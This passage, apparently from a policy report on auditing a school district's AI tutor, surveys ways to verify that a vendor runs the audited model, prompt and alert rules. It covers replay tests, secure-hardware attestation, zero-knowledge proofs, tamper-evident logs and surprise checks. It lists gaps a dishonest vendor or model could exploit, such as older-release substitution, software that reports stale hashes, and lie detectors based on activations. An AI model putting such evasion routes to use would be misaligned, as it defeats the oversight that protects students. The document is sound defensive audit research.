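| Does a difference in feedback come from the vendor's prompt? | The system prompt, and query access to the model without it | Tests of the finished product combine the effects of both |
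| Did the vendor's fine-tuning cause the difference? | Query access to the model before and after fine-tuning, plus the training examples to trace the cause | The finished product doesn't show what the model was like before |
| Does the model hold information about a student that its replies don't reveal? | Activations, possibly through an interface on the developer's servers | A model can hold information without showing it in its replies |
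| Is the model giving an answer that it would otherwise get right as false? | At least one hidden layer for most models, and a detector tested on that kind of lie | Detectors that use only text are less accurate, and for some models much less |
| Is the company substituting answers during the audit? | The scores behind the answers, and preferably hidden layers | With bare predictions, detection was no better than chance |
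| Did the vendor know about a fault before release? | Internal test results and interviews with staff | The finished product contains no record of what its makers knew |
| Does anyone at the school act on the alerts? | The school's own records and interviews with staff | Neither the model nor the vendor's code contains this information |

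## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An audit's findings apply only to the version the auditor tested. If the vendor edits the system prompt a week later, the report describes a tutor students no longer use. The findings are also of little use if the auditor's test accounts reached one system while students were using another, whether the vendor meant to deceive the auditor or was only trying out an update in some schools.

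*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone then has to notice the change, which is difficult because a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives only text, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) includes tests of "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without being the official service. Answers from one seller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically distinguishable from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. A district would struggle to tell an honest vendor from a dishonest one by reading replies, although these results are not evidence about school vendors.

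### Comparing replies with a reference model

The easiest check uses only the system's replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this check as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same source. The auditor collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ. A difference too large to be due to chance means the service is not running the model as the auditor ran it.

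That may be perfectly innocent. Honest companies run the same model with different amounts of randomness, different penalties for repetition and different system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this:

1. The auditor sends the service 200 ordinary prompts and saves the replies.
2. She runs the claimed model on her own computer and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
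3. She adjusts for the service's randomness setting, which shifts all the replies together.
4. She counts the replies that are still very surprising. Depending on the model and the length of the replies, more than five to eight out of 200 raises an alarm.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Across 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a different model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test was much weaker when the other model was the previous release of the claimed model. In one such setting, it almost never raised an alarm, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the replies. A school would probably care about that case, because a vendor that delays an upgrade to save money is still running the previous release.

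The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so this test works only for openly available models. The largest that Mei and colleagues tested has 31 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). A system prompt added by the vendor can also cause a service to fail the audit. One service with such a prompt failed 79 percent of the audits with short replies and 99 percent of those with long ones.

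That sensitivity could help the district, which wants to know about any change to the tutor. The auditor could save several hundred of the tutor's replies on the day of the audit and compare them with new replies in January. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a two-sample test needs only two sets of replies, so nobody would need the weights. A clear difference would mean that the vendor or developer had changed the model, the prompt or a filter. The test would not detect a new alert threshold, because alerts do not appear in the replies.

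A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled replies. A company can also use the right model dishonestly by answering queries with the output for a different input, as in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

With the company's help, an auditor can do a stricter check. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the auditor uses the same seed as the company, the auditor can rerun a reply and expect nearly the same text. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the company stores a small fingerprint of the model's calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A checker with the model can verify the fingerprint faster than the model wrote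 the reply. The method produced no false alarms and no misses in the paper's tests. The checker needs the model's weights, so for most school products it has to be the developer or an auditor the developer trusts.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular program or model ran on particular hardware. It depends on hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest edit changes it, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

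Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Their audit works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts up from published software. The secure chip hashes that software and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
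3. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
4. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When somebody later uses the model, a new sealed environment looks up the statement and hashes the model it has loaded. If the hashes differ, it stops. If they match, it signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

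The last step deals directly with the district's problem, because each reply comes with evidence that the audited model wrote it.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into memory, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside any sealed environment. A student using the prototype would wait almost two minutes for a 200-token hint. At the researchers' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 covers only the switch from a GPU to an ordinary processor, which accounts for most of the extra cost. Sealing the processor then multiplied the cost by about 2.2.

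Newer GPUs can run sealed environments themselves, which Schnabl and colleagues expected to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The overhead may be far lower, since *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which sealing reduced output by 2.9 percent when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it served one. Model size is the harder limit, because the largest models need several GPUs and in 2025 a sealed environment could not extend over more than one.

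Attestation also requires trust in the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose which one to trust, but then an attacker who compromises any one of these products can leak the model.

Compression can also change how a model behaves. The compressed prototype answered 51.4 percent of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9 percent. A developer that audits a compressed copy and sells the full model can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

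### Sending the auditor's code to the data

The sealed environment is also a form of remote audit, in which the auditor's program runs where the model or data is kept and returns only the result. The developer never sees the test questions, so it cannot prepare for them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

For the district, a sealed environment could do the job that the Dutch investigators gave to a national statistics office. The vendor would send in its encrypted alert logs, and the district would send in its encrypted list of disability plans and follow-up notes. The auditor's program would return only the number of students with plans, the number without, and the number of false alarms in each group.

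A carelessly or maliciously written test program could include a child's message in its result, so somebody has to read the code before it runs. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions beforehand, and the sealed environment runs the program in isolation.

An auditor who receives only four numbers also cannot see what is odd about the data behind them. The investigators at OpenAI twice found, by reading their material, that it was incomplete. A program would have counted the alerts it was given without revealing that February was missing. The auditor should therefore have the program also report simple facts about the data, such as the number of messages per week, and should compare these with the district's own figures.

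### Proofs that do not reveal the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit in which a financial institution has to show that its credit scores come from the model it declared and had approved. In outline, such an audit has four steps:

1. The institution publishes a commitment, a short value like a hash that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them.
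2. The auditor chooses the inputs.
3. The institution runs the model and produces a proof that these outputs came from the committed weights.
4. The auditor checks the proof with a program that does not need the weights.

If the inputs come from a test with known answers, the auditor can calculate the score herself. The proof is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. But it takes a great deal of computing, because the institution must prove that every multiplication the model performed, or a well-chosen sample of them, was correct.

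The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly, but the published figures are hard to compare because the hardware, the length of text and what is proved all differ. *FairZK* (2025) proves that a model is fair by a measure calculated mainly from its parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2, an old language model, on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a timing of zkLLM, a 2024 system, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of many sizes. Solberg's Sable proves whole replies. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model, according to Solberg and Song, and Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to leave the company's normal service unchanged.

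| System | Largest model with a reported time | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | Under 1 billion | About 525 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after a much longer commitment to the weights |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
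| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens in batches, or roughly 72 times as long as reading the same text normally |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion with the full set of checks | About 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as writing the reply |

At these prices, a company could afford to prove the results of an audit but not every conversation. By Solberg's estimate, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for 200 invented disclosures of that length would cost about $13 and take one GPU five hours. If the district's students send 100,000 such messages a month, proving every reply would cost $6,400 and keep almost four GPUs busy all month.

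Song suggests proving 1 percent of replies. The company would first commit to every reply, so that it could not find out which ones were sampled and get only those right. If 100 replies in a month came from the wrong model, a 1 percent sample would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time.

The table leaves out several restrictions that matter for a school. One is that Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, a number the district's 100,000 messages would reach in about six days. Sable therefore suits openly available models.

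Sable and FlashProve also prove a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies slightly from one computer to another. Students would have to use that version for the proof to apply to them. Solberg's version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions, although for two others the scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within two percentage points. FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, accepts a shortened reply as valid. If a tutor's answer to a distressed student lost its last sentence, which gave a helpline number, the proof would still pass. (Solberg's company built a competing system, so it would be worth checking this against FlashProve's own documentation.)

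FlashProve-Next comes closest to what the district wants, because its commitment covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights. But with the default settings, it is guaranteed to detect a fault only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Its first version also leaves out models that work alongside the main one, such as separate classifiers, so the proof doesn't cover the tutor's alerts if they come from one.

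However, a classifier that only scores messages for risk could have fewer than the 47 million parameters that *FairZK* can handle, so a proof about the alerts might be practical well before one about the tutoring. The district would still have to decide whether *FairZK* measures the kind of fairness it cares about.

### Logs that the vendor cannot rewrite

Contracts and the AI Act can require a vendor to keep logs, but if the vendor holds the only copy, nobody else can tell whether it has edited them. A tamper-evident log makes later edits visible:

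1. The vendor records each message, reply and alert as usual, and hashes each record.
2. At the end of the day it combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left.
3. It sends that last hash to somebody else, such as a state agency or a group of districts, who stores it with the date.
4. When a parent complains in March about a reply from January, the vendor produces the record and the few hashes that connect it to that day's final one. The district repeats the calculation and checks that it arrives at the stored value.

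If the vendor has altered a single word, the hash values will not match. The children's messages stay with the vendor. With a common type of hash, the outside keeper stores 32 bytes a day. On a day with 4,000 records, the vendor needs twelve extra hashes to prove that any one record is genuine. The size of the model makes no difference, and hashing takes so little time that students would not notice it. Schnabl and colleagues use a public log of this general kind for their audit statements.

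The log shows that a record has not changed since the vendor made it, but the vendor may have recorded something incorrectly or not at all. The district can test for missing records by sending messages from accounts that look like any other student's, keeping copies, and asking for the matching entries a month later. It should not tell the vendor which accounts these are.

### A hash for the district's tutor

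The district could start with a simple version that needs no special hardware. Suppose it has the tutor audited in September.

1. The vendor writes down the name and version of the model, the full system prompt, and the alert rules with their threshold of 0.8. It adds a long random number to each of the three parts, hashes each one, and gives the district the three hashes. Without the random number, anybody could discover a threshold by hashing 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched.
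2. The auditor, who has signed a confidentiality agreement, receives the parts themselves and the random numbers. She recalculates the hashes, tests the tutor in that configuration, and names the hashes in her report.
3. From then on, the vendor's software hashes the settings it has loaded and stores the results with every reply and alert. The daily hash goes to the outside keeper.
4. In January, the district compares the hashes in the log with those in the auditor's report.

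If the first two hashes match and the third does not, the district knows that the vendor changed the alert rules, and it can find the first day with the new hash. It still doesn't know what the new rules are, but it can demand them under its contract and ask the auditor to repeat the alert tests. With this check, the mother of the student who wrote about a novel would have learned that the rules had changed shortly before her daughter's alert.

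| What happens after the audit | What the hashes show |
|---|---|
| The vendor lowers the alert threshold to 0.6 | That the alert rules changed, and when |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt | That the prompt changed, but not that the change is harmless |
| The developer updates the model without changing its name | Nothing, because the vendor can hash only the name |
| The vendor adds a filter that was not on the list | Nothing |
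| The safeguarding lead leaves and alerts go to an unread inbox | Nothing |
| The vendor's software reports the September hashes whatever it is running | Nothing |

Only the developer could fill the gap in the third row, by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. The district can deal with the unlisted filter by asking for a hash of all the vendor's code, although that hash would change with every minor repair. The vendor could address the false report in the last row by running its own code in a sealed environment that signs the hashes. This should cost much less than sealing a language model because the vendor's code does little calculation.

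Checking that the audited version is still in use does not fix a bad test. If the auditor's invented disclosures were all in careful adult English, hashes that matched all year would give the district strong evidence that its students were using the audited version, but that version would not have been tested on disclosures worded as students might write them.

### Whether legal powers would do more

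*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes cryptographic certification as a way to meet the public's need for an audit while letting a company keep its model hidden. Schnabl and colleagues argue that developers could give regulators clear assurances without exposing their weights, and that the cost of audits could move from poorly funded regulators to the companies.

The cryptographic tools greatly weaken the common excuse that an audit might leak the vendor's weights or students' messages, because neither has to leave its owner. But the vendor still has to agree to the audit. Changing the terms of the investigation at OpenAI could have been done by law, but not by any cryptographic method.

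The tools also check only the claim somebody has chosen to test. A proof that the tutor's hidden alert rules passed a fairness test is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't give the flagged student's mother the alert threshold. If the vendor wants to keep the threshold secret, somebody with authority still has to decide whether she may see it.

An unannounced check can test the model, the prompt, the filters, the alert rules and the school's own inbox together, including any part that nobody thought to hash. For example, a district officer could take a few minutes to send an invented disclosure from an account the vendor cannot recognise and see whether the safeguarding lead gets the alert. A regulator with the power to demand the running configuration without notice could also compare it with the version the auditor saw. This report has no measurements of surprise checks to compare with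 the overheads of the cryptographic systems, so the case for surprise checks rests on reasoning and on their use in other kinds of inspection.

A surprise check shows only what the tutor did on one day, and a check using a handful of messages would miss a rare fault. Hashes and outside logs cover the days between checks. They also make it easier to prove that a vendor's statement is false, because the vendor committed in advance to what it says it was running.

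A district with little money should first get the right to test without notice, then add the hashes and the outside log, which cost almost nothing. It can leave sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs to developers and regulators for now. If a developer offers either, the district should ask which parts of the tutor the evidence covers, since it may well not cover the safeguarding alerts.
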